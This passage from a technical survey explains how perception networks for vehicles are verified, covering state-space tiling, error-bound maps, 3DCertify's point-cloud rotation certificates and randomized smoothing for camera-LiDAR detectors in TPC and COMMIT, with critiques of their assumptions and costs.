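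Step 5 is necessary because a tile on the border between right and wrong labels would otherwise keep splitting. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) prove that the cutting step of a verifier called VERAPAK loses no part of the region, and that the process must end because a computer can represent only finitely many numbers. But by their formula, a range of 30 units could be halved 154 times before the computer ran out of numbers. With two variables, each round can quadruple the number of pieces, so a practical run needs a much earlier limit.

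The way a cell is cut also matters. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, distinguish "mixed" cells, which contain both good and bad states, from "loose" ones, where all the states are alike but the bounds are too wide to prove it. They cut a mixed cell along the predicted border between good and bad states, and a loose cell along the variable that most affects what the controller does. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, which has four state variables, halving every variable left 21.88% of the starting states undecided, while their method left 8.18% with the same computing budget. Part of the advantage arises because halving all four variables creates 16 new cells, while halving one creates two.

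A solver can also reuse work when a tile is split into smaller ones. If some combination of on and off ReLUs is impossible throughout a box, it is impossible in every smaller box inside it. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, store such combinations and reuse them, which made verification up to 1.9 times faster. Tiler's corner problem would have to be fixed before it could use this method. If Tiler finds a beam for a smaller tile that it missed for the larger one, the smaller tile's box is not inside the larger tile's box, and the stored combinations may not be valid.

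### A map of error sizes

The sign map can show only right or wrong, but the map for a network that estimates a quantity can show how large the error may be. Yang and Rinard's road-camera network, for example, estimates the camera's sideways offset, between −40 and 40 units, and the viewing angle, between −60° and 60°. Yang and Rinard divided this space into 960,000 tiles, and the solver took about 15 hours on 40 processors.

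For each tile, they compare the range of true values [l, u] with the range of possible network outputs [l′, u′] and compute the error bound

e = max(u′ − l, u − l′).

If the true offsets in a tile run from 10.0 to 10.1 and the outputs from 9.2 to 10.9, the bound is 0.9 units. Even a perfect network would get a bound of 0.1, the width of the tile, because the formula compares the two ranges without tracking which output belongs to which position. This is one of two sources of slack in the bound. The other is the extra space in the boxes, and both shrink as the tiles get smaller.

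The results for the whole space are:

| | Offset (units) | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error found by sampling | 9.12 | 4.08° |
| Proved bound on the largest error | 12.66 | 7.13° |
| Proved bound on 99% of the space | 2.65 | 3.69° |

Yang and Rinard suggest reading a unit as about 5 centimetres. At that scale, the proof allows an offset error of up to 63 centimetres somewhere on the map, but no more than 13 centimetres on 99% of it. A network with errors as large as 63 centimetres everywhere would have the same maximum of 12.66 units but would be far worse to drive with.

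In most of the regions with large error bounds, the network does make large errors, so the map is a reasonable guide to where it needs more training. When Yang and Rinard compared the bounds with the errors they had found by sampling, the gap in offset was below 1.41 units on 99% of the space.

The 99% figure measures area on the map, but a car doesn't spend equal time in every part of it. Positions within 4 units of the middle of a lane and within 6° of straight ahead make up exactly 1% of the state space, yet an ordinary car would spend much of its time there. If these were the worst 1% of tiles, the network would be useless despite the 99% figure. An engineer therefore has to check where the bad tiles are, and preferably weight the map by how often a vehicle visits each part.

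Errors that depend on position also matter for methods that rely on recorded data. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) computes a separate error limit for each region of the state space. Its guarantees are statistical and hold with a chosen confidence. The regional limits led to much tighter predictions of where a vehicle could end up than limits that vary only over time.

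### Checking inputs while driving

The proof covers only inputs that the state space can produce, so a vehicle needs a way to detect when it has left that space. Yang and Rinard keep the bounding boxes after verification and test whether each new input lies in any of them. If the input is outside every box, the system warns that no guarantee applies.

In a test on the road-camera network, the check accepted all 500 ordinary images from the scene. It rejected all 500 similar images with random noise on every pixel and all 500 images of a wider road with a double centreline.

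The noisy images were an easy test because the upper half of every image in this scene is sky of uniform brightness. The boxes allow only one value for those 512 pixels, so almost any noise there puts the image outside every box. A faded line or a faint shadow on the road would be a more useful test.

Searching all the boxes took 1.04 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car. Yang and Rinard cut this to 0.04 seconds by using the network's estimate to narrow the search. If the image is legitimate, the true offset lies within 12.66 units of the estimate and the true angle within 7.13°, so only tiles in that window need checking. The window covers about 32% of the offsets and 12% of the angles, or just under 4% of the tiles, which accounts almost exactly for the 26-fold speed-up.

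The shortcut doesn't carry over directly to the sign classifier. Searching only the boxes for the predicted shape would cut the work by two thirds, but it could miss a box that voids the guarantee. For example, a scan labelled "square" could also lie in the box of an unverified circle tile.

An input inside a box may still come from outside the state space. Yang and Rinard say in their slides that such an input is either possible or close to a possible one. If the box is small, they say, it is reasonable to assume the same answer is right for the input and the possible one near it. The sign classifier's boxes are often not small, since an edge beam's reading can be anywhere from about 30 to 300.

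Even an exact check on the scan can miss a sign that the specification doesn't cover. Suppose the vehicle meets an octagonal stop sign, 10 units across, which is not among the three shapes. When the sign is head-on at 60 units, the four corner beams miss it, as they miss the circle. The other 32 beams hit it at the same distances, so its noise-free scan is identical to the circle's. The check accepts the scan, and a network that passed the circle's tile must classify it as a circle. No test of the scan alone can prevent this mistake. An input outside all the boxes is good evidence that something is wrong, but an input inside a box doesn't establish that the world matches the specification.

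### The cost of a more realistic scene

The sign map has two continuous variables. If an engineer also wanted to cover a range of sensor heights and a range of sign sizes, and divided each into 20 intervals, every tile would become 400. At the same time per tile, the coarse run, which took 17,124 seconds, would take 6.85 million seconds, or about 79 days.

The binarized network is nearly 500 times faster, so it would need just under four hours for the same map. But adding two variables with 20 intervals each, such as the tilt of the sign and the tilt of the sensor, would multiply the time by 400, to about 65 days. Parallel computing has the same limitation. The tiles are independent, so a hundred times the hardware would cut 79 days to 19 hours, but two more such variables would more than cancel that gain.

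Dividing the state space instead of the input space keeps the number of tiles independent of the number of readings in a scan, which is its main advantage. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* that splitting the inputs scales poorly beyond low-dimensional data. Halving the range of each of the sign scan's 1,024 readings once would create 2¹⁰²⁴ pieces.

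The estimate of 79 days is probably too low, because 20 height intervals may be too few. If the sensor's height varied by 10 units in total, each interval would span half a unit. From 30 units away, neighbouring beams land 0.75 units apart, so the top edge of a square would cross a row of beams in about two thirds of the intervals. The current distance steps move a beam at the edge of the sign by only 0.04 units at that range. Height steps that small would require about 240 intervals, raising the estimate from 79 days to more than two and a half years.

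For larger state spaces, Yang and Rinard suggest verifying selected regions. A manufacturer that always mounts the sensor at one known height could drop that variable, which would reduce the 79 days to four.

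## Classifying point clouds of objects that are turned, tapered or twisted

The sign classifier had to cover three fixed shapes, but real objects vary continuously in shape. For example, vans differ in length, and a post may lean after a car hits it. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) presents 3DCertify, a verifier for this kind of variation. 3DCertify takes a labelled point cloud (a set of 3D points on an object's surface) and a formula that turns, leans, tapers or twists the cloud by a variable amount. It then tries to prove that the network gives the right label for every amount within a stated range.

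Each proof applies to one example object, such as a correctly labelled chair, and covers every turned or tapered version of it within the range. It does not cover other chairs. Whoever sets the range must make sure the label stays correct throughout it, because a cup that widens enough towards the top becomes a bowl.

### A network that takes points in any order

The points in a point cloud have no natural order, so a network should give the same label however they are listed. *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) runs the same small network on each point separately, turning the point's three coordinates into a list of numbers called features. For each feature, PointNet keeps only the largest value found at any point. These maxima don't depend on the order of the points, and a final network turns them into a score for each class.

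Suppose three points have two features each, with values (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4). The feature maxima are 0.7 and 0.9, regardless of the order of the points. Deleting the third point doesn't change them, because it supplies neither maximum. Qi and colleagues call the points that supply a maximum "critical", and there are at most as many critical points as features.

Lorenz and colleagues verified a network that computes 1,024 features per point and has about 800,000 weights. They left out PointNet's T-Nets, small networks that realign the cloud first, because verifiers of this kind can't bound them efficiently.

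### Shape changes as parameters

Preprocessing centres each cloud and scales it to fit a sphere of radius 1, with z pointing up. A point (x, y, z) then moves as follows:

| Change | New position |
|---|---|
| Rotation about the vertical axis | (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ, z) |
| Shear | (x + θ₁z, y + θ₂z, z) |
| Taper | (sx, sy, z), where s = 1 + θ₂z + ½θ₁²z |
| Twist | (x cos(θz) − y sin(θz), x sin(θz) + y cos(θz), z) |

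Shearing makes the object lean. Tapering widens or narrows each horizontal slice according to its height. For example, if both tapering parameters are 0.1, a slice at height 1 becomes 10.5% wider. Twisting turns each slice by an angle proportional to its height. The formulas can be chained, for example to taper an object and then turn it.

### One point through a small rotation

Rotating the point (0.6, 0.8, 0) about the z-axis by an angle θ within ±3° (±0.0524 radians) gives x-coordinates from 0.557 to 0.641 and y-coordinates from 0.768 to 0.830. A bounding box includes the point where both coordinates are at their maximum, but the rotation never reaches it because y rises as x falls.

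3DCertify instead encloses each coordinate between two parallel lines in θ. It takes the tangent line at the middle of the range, t, and limits the error R that the tangent makes:

f(θ) = f(t) + (θ − t) · f′(t) + R,  with R = ½(θ − t)² · f″(ξ)

Here ξ is an unknown value between t and θ. Interval arithmetic bounds R over all possible values of both. For the x-coordinate, t = 0 and the tangent is 0.6 − 0.8θ. The second derivative, −0.6 cos ξ + 0.8 sin ξ, lies between −0.642 and −0.557, and θ² is at most 0.00275, so R lies between −0.00088 and 0. The same steps for y give

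0.6 − 0.8θ − 0.00088 ≤ x′ ≤ 0.6 − 0.8θ
0.8 + 0.6θ − 0.00114 ≤ y′ ≤ 0.8 + 0.6θ

The benefit appears once the network combines the coordinates. Suppose a unit in the first layer computes 0.6x′ + 0.8y′. The bounding box gives a range of 0.948 to 1.049 for the result. With the lines, the θ terms cancel and the range is 0.9985 to 1, which is about 70 times narrower and almost exactly the true range. The lines also preserve the relationships between different points, because all the points turn by the same θ.

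The error grows with the square of the range, so the lines work poorly for large rotations. In an example from Lorenz and colleagues, the point (1, 1, 1) is turned by up to 90° either way, and R for the x-coordinate runs from −2.47 to 1.23. They therefore split rotations into 2° pieces and verify each separately. A range of ±60° about one axis takes 60 pieces, but the same range about each of three axes would take 216,000.

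Lorenz and colleagues also adapted an older method that searches for nearly the tightest possible lines. It certified about as many objects as the tangent method, but took 65 seconds to compute the lines for a combined twist, taper and rotation, compared with 65 milliseconds for the tangent method. They suggest that the tangent method could suit real-time use. That seems optimistic, because the verifier still has to analyse the network, which took more than a minute on average for a cloud of 64 points.

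### Bounding the maximum

3DCertify passes the lines to DeepPoly, an existing verifier that carries linear bounds from layer to layer. DeepPoly handles the layers before the maximum well but loses a lot of precision at the maximum. Its upper bound there is a constant, the highest value any input could reach, so it no longer depends on θ. Image networks usually take the maximum of a few neighbouring values, whereas PointNet takes it over the whole cloud, 1,024 times.

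Lorenz and colleagues illustrate their improvement with two inputs. Let y be the larger of x₁, which lies between −1 and 0.25, and x₂, which lies between 0 and 1. DeepPoly's upper limit is y ≤ 1. Theirs is

y ≤ 0.25 + 0.75x₂.

If x₂ is 0.2, y can't really exceed 0.25. The new limit allows 0.4 and the old one allows 1.

3DCertify finds such a line by computing the smallest convex region that contains every possible combination of inputs and output, and keeping one of its upper faces. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so 3DCertify takes the maximum of each group of up to ten values, then the maximum of those results.

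The better limit matters most for large clouds. For a rotation of ±3° about the vertical axis, in a single piece, the certified shares were:

| Points in the cloud | DeepPoly's limit | Improved limit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95.1% | 97.5% |
| 64 | 91.3% | 93.5% |
| 256 | 51.1% | 66.7% |
| 1,024 | 28.1% | 37.1% |

Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced the convex region with a direct formula. Let xᵢ be the input with the highest upper limit uᵢ, let lᵢ be its lower limit, and let uⱼ be the second-highest upper limit. Unless xᵢ is certain to be the largest input, in which case y = xᵢ, they use

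y ≤ uⱼ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)(xᵢ − lᵢ) / (uᵢ − lᵢ).

In the example above, the formula gives the same line, 0.25 + 0.75x₂. The tests used 64-point clouds in which every coordinate could shift independently by up to 0.005. The formula certified 47.7% of objects in 37 seconds each, compared with 40.7% in 96 seconds each for 3DCertify.

Current verifiers have much of this built in. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the verifier α,β-CROWN supports both maxima and trigonometric functions. It can also process tens of thousands of pieces of a parameter range at once on a graphics processor (*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, 2026), far more than the 60 pieces of a ±60° rotation.

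### What 3DCertify certified

Lorenz and colleagues used ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer models of objects in 40 categories, such as tables and airplanes. They drew 100 test objects, mostly with 64 points each, and report shares of the objects that the network classified correctly to begin with. The percentages imply that there were 92 of these. With rotations cut into 2° pieces, the results in 2021 were:

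| Rotation | Range | Certified with boxes | Certified with lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical axis only | ±60° | 54.3% | 95.7% |
| Two axes | ±10° | 3.3% | 73.9% |
| All three axes | ±5° | 0% | 58.7% |

For changes of shape, the certified ranges were smaller:

| Change | Smaller range | Certified | Larger range | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shear | ±0.02 | 93.5% | ±0.03 | 70.7% |
| Taper | ±0.1 | 81.5% | ±0.2 | 28.3% |
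| Twist | ±10 | 76.1% | ±20 | 23.9% |
| Twist, taper and vertical rotation | ±10, ±0.1, ±1° | 20.7% | ±20, ±0.2, ±1° | 5.4% |

Lorenz and colleagues give no unit for the twist, but only degrees per unit of height make sense.

Loose bounds account for many of the failures. 3DCertify certified 8 of the 92 objects when it treated a rotation of ±1.5° about all three axes as a single piece. When it split the rotation into 2° pieces, it certified 54 objects over ±5°, a range that includes ±1.5°. At least 46 of the 84 failures at ±1.5° were therefore false alarms. Some of the failures for shear, taper and twist probably were too. Shear moves points along straight lines, so any looseness there comes from the bounds on the network.

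Lorenz and colleagues also cite an attack that succeeded 95% of the time using rotations of no more than 2.81° about three axes. They conclude that the same model can't be certified beyond such small angles. But they proved that their own network keeps the same label for 58.7% of the objects throughout a larger range of angles, so the attacked network must have differed from theirs in some way that affects robustness to rotation.

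Sensor noise can also move each point independently. When every coordinate could shift by up to 0.01, Lorenz and colleagues certified none of the objects for an ordinarily trained network on 64-point clouds. Training the network to have tight interval bounds raised the certified share to 91.4%, but accuracy fell from 85.7% to 77.6%, or about one more mistake in every twelve objects. With the same training on 2,048-point clouds, they certified 94.9% of the objects, and accuracy was 77.4%.

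### Newer certificates for point clouds

Most of the more recent work does not cover rotation or changes in shape. *TPC* (2022) is an exception, and uses randomized smoothing. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) presents FreqCert, a deterministic method for certifying classifications against small shifts of the points. It sorts the points into 32 overlapping groups by their role in the overall shape, classifies each group, and takes a vote.

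FreqCert's proof is invalid. It relies on small shifts leaving every point in its group, but the classifier also receives the shifted coordinates, and the proof doesn't rule out a change in its vote. One step also requires 2x + x² to be smaller than x/2 for small positive x, which is false. Even if the result could be repaired, it would cover very little rotation. FreqCert's certified accuracy on ModelNet40 reaches zero at a total shift of about 0.12, measured as the square root of the summed squared shifts. If 1,024 points typically lie half a unit from the axis, a rotation of 0.43° produces a shift that large.

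Network size is less of an obstacle than it was in 2021. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) give deterministic certificates for image classifiers with one to two billion weights, over a thousand times as many as the PointNet above. They designed the network so that its output can't change faster than its input. Their certificates cover small changes to pixels, so a similar design for point clouds would still need a separate way to handle rotation and shape.

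### When the sensor hits different points

3DCertify moves a fixed set of points, but a real sensor hits different parts of the surface when the object turns. Imagine a cube with 2-metre sides, far enough away that the beams arrive practically parallel and 10 cm apart. Head-on, 20 rows and 20 columns of beams hit the front. Now turn the cube by 45° about its vertical axis:

| | Points on the front face | Points on the side face |
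|---|---|---|
| Original scan, head-on | 400 | 0 |
| Original points, turned by 45° | 400 | 0 |
| New scan of the turned cube | 280 | 280 |

A certificate for the turned points covers a flat plate seen at an angle, but in a real scan of the turned object, half of the returns come from a face that had no points before the turn.

The points in ModelNet40 come from the whole surface of each model, including the back, so turning a cloud gives the cloud of the turned object. A LiDAR on a vehicle records only the surfaces facing it, and these change as the object turns. The 95.7% certified at ±60° therefore doesn't carry over to a LiDAR on a vehicle.

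A small rotation can also make nearly every coordinate that the network receives jump at once. When the cube has turned by about 2.9°, a column of 20 beams that previously missed it hits the back edge of the side face, 2 metres behind the front. The cloud is then much deeper, so centring and scaling it shrinks the front face to about 58% of its previous size. In 3DCertify's model, by contrast, a rotation of 2.9° moves no point by more than about 0.05 units.

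Qi and colleagues proved that adding points to a cloud leaves PointNet's output unchanged if the critical points remain and the new points raise none of the maxima. But rescaling moves the critical points, and a point 2 metres behind all the others is quite likely to raise at least one of the 1,024 maxima.

*PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) certifies classifications against an attacker who can add or delete a limited number of points anywhere. It divides a cloud of 10,000 points into 400 small ones, classifies each, and takes a vote. One added point can change only one vote, so the guarantee is deterministic. The guarantee held for 79% of ModelNet40 objects when the attacker could change 50 points. Even a unanimous vote tolerates at most 200 added points, or 2% of the cloud, whereas a rotation changes the coordinates of every point.

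A certificate for a turning object would have to start from the object's surface and compute where each beam lands, as Tiler does for the sign. The linear bounds would still be useful, because a beam's landing point moves smoothly while the beam stays on one face. For the cube, beams move on or off a face at only 14 angles between 0° and 45°, so a verifier could split the range at those angles and use linear bounds in between. The proof would also have to include the preprocessing, so it would be simpler to train the network on coordinates in metres and skip the rescaling.

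With more parameters, such as the cube's length or the sensor's height, these angles become curves and surfaces in the state space, and some tiles inevitably contain parts of them. In such a tile, some beams may or may not hit the object. PointNet's maximum suits this case well, because a point that may be missing can raise the upper limit of a feature but not the lower one. If a point that is always present has a feature value between 0.4 and 0.5, and a point that may be missing has one between 0.2 and 0.9, the maximum lies between 0.4 and 0.9.

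## Detecting a car that turns or moves, with camera and LiDAR together

A vehicle following another car must locate that car as well as identify it, so its software includes a detector that draws a 3D box around each object it finds and gives the box a confidence score between 0 and 1. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies such detectors when the car ahead turns or its distance changes. Some of these detectors combine a camera with a LiDAR, using large networks and complicated rules for merging the two, which makes solvers like Tiler's hard to apply. COMMIT uses randomized smoothing, a statistical method that only requires running the detector.

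### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from a trained one. The program adds fresh Gaussian noise to every number in many copies of the input, runs the original network on each copy and returns the most common label. The guarantee applies to this smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

It works because a small change to the input barely changes the collection of noisy copies. Suppose the network answers "car" on 90% of the noisy copies of an input, and the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.25. Now move the input by a distance r, the square root of the summed squared changes. In the worst case, all the network's mistakes lie beyond a flat boundary directly in the path of the move. A bell curve has 10% of its area beyond 1.28σ, so the boundary starts 0.32 away from the input, and after the move it is 0.32 − r away. The share of "car" answers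 is therefore still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where p is the original share, Φ(z) is the fraction of a bell curve below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For r = 0.1 this gives 81%, and "car" keeps its majority for any r below 0.32. The bound holds whatever the network's architecture, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes. If the program also bounds the runner-up's share, the certified distance becomes half of σ times the difference between the two values of Φ⁻¹ (*Position* (2025) gives this form).

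The steps above are proved, but the program has to estimate p, the true share of runs that return "car", by sampling because it can't compute the smoothed output directly for a general network. If 950 of 1,000 runs return "car", the true share is at least 92.5% with 99.9% confidence, so the certified distance is 1.44σ instead of the 1.64σ that a true share of 95% would give. Even if all 1,000 runs agree, the lower bound at the same confidence is 99.3%, which limits the distance to 2.46σ. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that sampling gives a lower bound above the true share. If it doesn't, the guarantee covers every input within the certified distance.

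### From sampled rotations to all rotations

*TPC* applied this method to point-cloud classifiers. For turns about the vertical axis, it randomizes the angle instead of the coordinates. A turn of 10° followed by one of 5° is a turn of 15°, so turning the object only shifts the noise, and the bound applies with r as an angle. *TPC* certified the correct label at every angle for 81.3% of the ModelNet40 test objects, using clouds of 64 points.

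Rotations about different axes don't add up like this. For those, TPC adds noise to the coordinates, takes the vote at many sampled rotations, and bounds how far the points can move between samples. A point at distance d from the centre moves along an arc of length θd when it turns by θ radians, so its straight-line movement is no larger. For the whole cloud, the movement is at most

θ · √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²).

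Suppose a cloud has 1,000 points, each 0.7 from the centre, and the car's angle is 0.01° (0.000175 radians) from the nearest sample. The square root of the sum of the squared distances is 22.1, and multiplying it by the angle shows that the cloud moves by at most 0.004. With σ at 0.25, a vote of 50.6% at the sampled rotation is enough to keep the majority. Wider spacing takes fewer runs, but with a gap of 1° the movement could reach 0.39 and the vote would have to be 94%.

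TPC certified 69.2% of objects for turns of up to 10° about any axis, and 55.5% for up to 15°. For twists of up to 20° per unit of height, it certified 83.8%, compared with 20.3% for 3DCertify. TPC's results tend to improve with larger point clouds, because networks trained on more points are more accurate and label more of the noisy copies correctly. Its guarantees hold with 99.9% confidence, whereas 3DCertify's are proven. Both methods move a fixed set of points, so neither covers the new points that a LiDAR hits when an object turns.

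### Two sensors and a confidence score

COMMIT also samples positions, 0.1° apart for rotation and 1 cm apart for distance. For each step between neighbouring samples, it calculates how far the image moves, Mₓ, and how far the point cloud moves, Mₚ. Pixels and coordinates have different scales, so each sensor can have its own noise level, and the combined movement is

ε = √(Mₓ²/σₓ² + Mₚ²/σₚ²).

The detector outputs a score, so COMMIT takes the median score of the noisy runs instead of a vote. Suppose both movements are 0.1 and both noise levels are 0.25, which makes ε about 0.57. Let c be the score that 28.6% of the noisy runs fall below at the sampled angle. The smoothing bound also limits how much this share can rise. A movement of 0.57 can raise it to at most 50%, so the median is at least c at every angle in the step.

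COMMIT would use roughly the 230th-lowest of 1,000 scores, instead of the 286th, to allow for sampling error across 600 steps. If that score is at least 0.8 in every step, COMMIT certifies detection over the whole range.

The argument depends on the largest movement anywhere within a step, but COMMIT measures only the movement from one end to the other. Huang and colleagues assume that no two positions within a small step differ by more than its ends do. They concede that this is hard to prove and support it with measurements on images, not on point clouds. The assumption can fail for LiDAR if a beam hits the car in the middle of a step but misses it at both ends, which is similar to how Tiler misses the sign's corner.

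Jumps that do show up at the ends are a bigger problem. With 1,000 runs, COMMIT can't certify a step if ε exceeds about 2.35, so at a noise level of 0.25 the whole cloud may move by no more than 0.59. If coordinates are in metres, as is usual for such detectors, turning 1,000 points that lie 1.5 metres from the car's centre by 0.1° moves the cloud by only 0.08. But if a single beam slides off the car onto a wall five metres behind it, its point moves by about five metres, which is far over the limit.

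A real LiDAR would record many such jumps while a car turns through 60°, yet COMMIT certified one detector over that whole range in every scene. This suggests that the calculation rotated the points with the car or otherwise left out the jumps. If so, the certificates don't apply to real scans, and anyone reusing the method should check this first.

### Bounding the overlap of two boxes

A detection with a high score is of little use if its box is in the wrong place. The usual measure of a box's accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the volume that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that don't overlap.

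Seven numbers describe a box: three for its centre, three for its size and one for its heading. COMMIT takes the median of each number over the noisy runs and bounds that median with a low and a high percentile. It then divides the smallest possible intersection by the largest possible union.

The second step can give a very loose bound. Suppose the true box is 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, and the predicted box has the right size, height and heading, but its centre may be off by up to 30 cm both lengthwise and sideways. The worst possible IoU is 0.65. COMMIT encloses all possible positions in a rectangle of 4.6 by 2.6 metres and subtracts all of the rectangle's area outside the true box from the overlap. This counts the overhang on all four sides, although any one predicted box can stick out on only two, so the resulting bound is 0.34.

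In this example, COMMIT can certify an IoU of 0.5 only if the centre is off by no more than about 21 cm in each direction, and 0.8 only if it is off by no more than about 7 cm. COMMIT certified none of the four original detectors at 0.8 over any range. A better calculation of the overlap might raise the certified rates without changing the detectors.

The stated confidence is also too high for the boxes. COMMIT's target is 95% per scene, and the published procedure divides the allowed 5% error among the steps but not among the two limits on each of the seven numbers. The rigorous guarantee is much weaker than 95% as a result. Correcting this would shift the percentiles only slightly, so the results would probably change little.

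### Certified and measured rates

Huang and colleagues used CARLA, a driving simulator, to build 62 scenes for rotation and 62 for distance. Each scene has a car ahead, in one of three colours, with or without buildings and pedestrians. The car turns by up to 30° either way in the rotation scenes and stands 10 to 15 metres away in the distance scenes. The noise level for both sensors was 0.25 for rotation and 0.5 for distance. All the detectors detected the car and located it correctly in every unaltered scene.

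The tables count a car as detected if the score is at least 0.8 throughout the range, and its box as good if the IoU is at least 0.5 throughout. The measured rates come from testing positions ten times more finely spaced than COMMIT's steps. For rotation they are:

| Detector | Sensors | Detected, original | Detected, smoothed | Detected, certified | Good box, smoothed | Good box, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
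| MonoCon | Camera | 32.3% | 80.6% | 75.8% | 3.2% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 1.6% | 0% | 0% | 54.8% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 3.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 98.4% | 53.2% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

For distance they are:

| Detector | Detected, original | Detected, smoothed | Detected, certified | Good box, smoothed | Good box, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | 27.4% | 27.4% | 27.4% | 1.6% | 0% |
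| SECOND | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 0% |
| CLOCs | 64.5% | 83.9% | 61.3% | 80.6% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8.1% | 0% |

The true rate for a smoothed detector lies between the certified and measured rates. For detection under rotation, the two are nearly equal, so the certificates could hardly be better. For bounding boxes, the gap is often wide.

Some of the published figures can't be right. For SECOND within ±10°, the main results show a certified good box in all 62 scenes, but a separate comparison of sampling methods shows none in 15 of them. The conference version, by Huang, Chu and colleagues (2025), adds a fifth detector, MVX-Net, which combines both sensors. At ±30°, MVX-Net's certified detection rate is 99.71% and its measured rate is 93.55%. A certified rate can't exceed a measured one, and no number of scenes out of 62 gives 99.71%.

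### Why detection and overlap give different rankings

Under rotation, FocalsConv ranks first for detecting the car, which it does with high confidence, but last for placing the box around it. In the measured runs at ±30°, its IoU drops below 0.5 in every scene but always stays above 0.3. Because the box also fails in these measurements, loose bounds can't be the explanation.

SECOND has the opposite problem, with boxes that hold up fairly well but low scores. At ±30°, COMMIT certified detection in every scene with a score threshold of 0.2, in 62.9% of scenes with 0.5, and in none with 0.8. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean the same thing for every detector, so comparing detectors at a single threshold partly ranks them by how high their scores tend to be. An engineer could lower SECOND's threshold, but this would probably cause more false alarms.

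COMMIT doesn't measure false alarms, because every scene contains a car. Its detection test also takes the highest score of any box labelled as a car, wherever that box is, so a program that always reported a car with a score of 0.9 would pass this test everywhere and fail only the overlap test. For a vehicle that has to brake in time, I would treat the overlap result as more important than the detection result.

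Huang and colleagues conclude that combining sensors makes detectors more robust. The best evidence is the comparison between SECOND and CLOCs, because CLOCs contains SECOND and adds a camera-based detector. Under rotation, the certified rate for detection is 0% with SECOND and 50.0% with CLOCs, and the rate for boxes is 0% and 53.2%. But the camera-only MonoCon beats CLOCs on detection under rotation, and FocalsConv fails completely when the car's distance changes, despite using both sensors. Huang and colleagues suspect that FocalsConv depends too heavily on the image.

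*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five ways of combining camera and radar and also found that fusion alone does not make a system robust. Disturbing the camera image did far more damage than disturbing the radar, largely because the designs relied mainly on the camera. A second sensor helps only if the system gives it enough weight when the first fails.

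### What the certificates cost

Certifying one scene for rotation takes 600,000 runs of the detector, 1,000 for each of 600 angle steps, which is more than eight hours at 20 runs a second. If the car's angle and distance varied together, the 600 angle steps and 500 distance steps would make 300,000 combinations, and certifying one scene would take almost six months.

This work happens before the vehicle is on the road, but smoothing also requires computation during driving. At ten frames a second, taking the median of 1,000 runs for each frame requires 10,000 runs a second. Using 100 runs per frame takes less computation, but their median can easily fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the noisy score distribution. The certificate covers the exact median, so a vehicle that estimates it from few runs needs an additional safety margin.

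Smoothing can also make a detector worse. Within ±20°, the original CLOCs detected the car in every scene, but the smoothed version detected it in only half. At ±30°, the smoothed version was much better. Noise of 0.25 metres on every coordinate blurs the shape of a car considerably, and designers have to weigh this against the larger movements that the noise lets them certify.

The scenes are also a narrow sample. All of them come from 15 places in one simulated town, which also supplied the training images, and 40 of the 62 rotation scenes come from four of those places. The images are only 64 by 87 pixels. Each certificate covers one car in one setting while one variable changes, so the percentages measure how often the method succeeds in these scenes, not how often a detector would be right on real roads.

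### Newer approaches

Later work mostly addresses parts of the problem. *MMCert* certifies models with several kinds of input against limited changes to all of them, but doesn't link those changes to the movement of an object. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) aims to reduce the computation needed for certification by calculating the effect of the noise, treating the network as linear near the input. It reports large gains on image classifiers. Treating the network as linear is an approximation, so a safety case would have to show that the resulting error is small enough.

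Detectors remain much harder to certify than classifiers, because a certificate has to account for a varying number of bounding boxes, their positions and the step that removes duplicates. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, describe certified defences for detectors as "still at an early stage". The formal methods they review cover single-object detectors and a runway detector that takes 128 by 128 pixel images.

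Lébé and colleagues limit how fast most of the network's output can change with its input. This gives no certificate for the final boxes, but it needs only one run per image. On KITTI, a set of real street scenes, one such detector scored 74.7 on unaltered images, and the ordinary version scored 78.7. Under an attack on the labels, it scored 69.0 and the ordinary version 35.1. For a car that has to process every frame in real time, this may be a more practical way to make detection robust than a thousand noisy runs.

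*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) records whether the camera and the LiDAR each detected each of 400,000 objects, and uses these records to map how reliable each sensor is at each location. The map comes from tests, so it proves nothing about untested positions. But verifiers could use it to focus resource-intensive certification runs on places where one sensor often fails and the detector has to rely on the other.

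## Recognising signs and scenes from a moving camera

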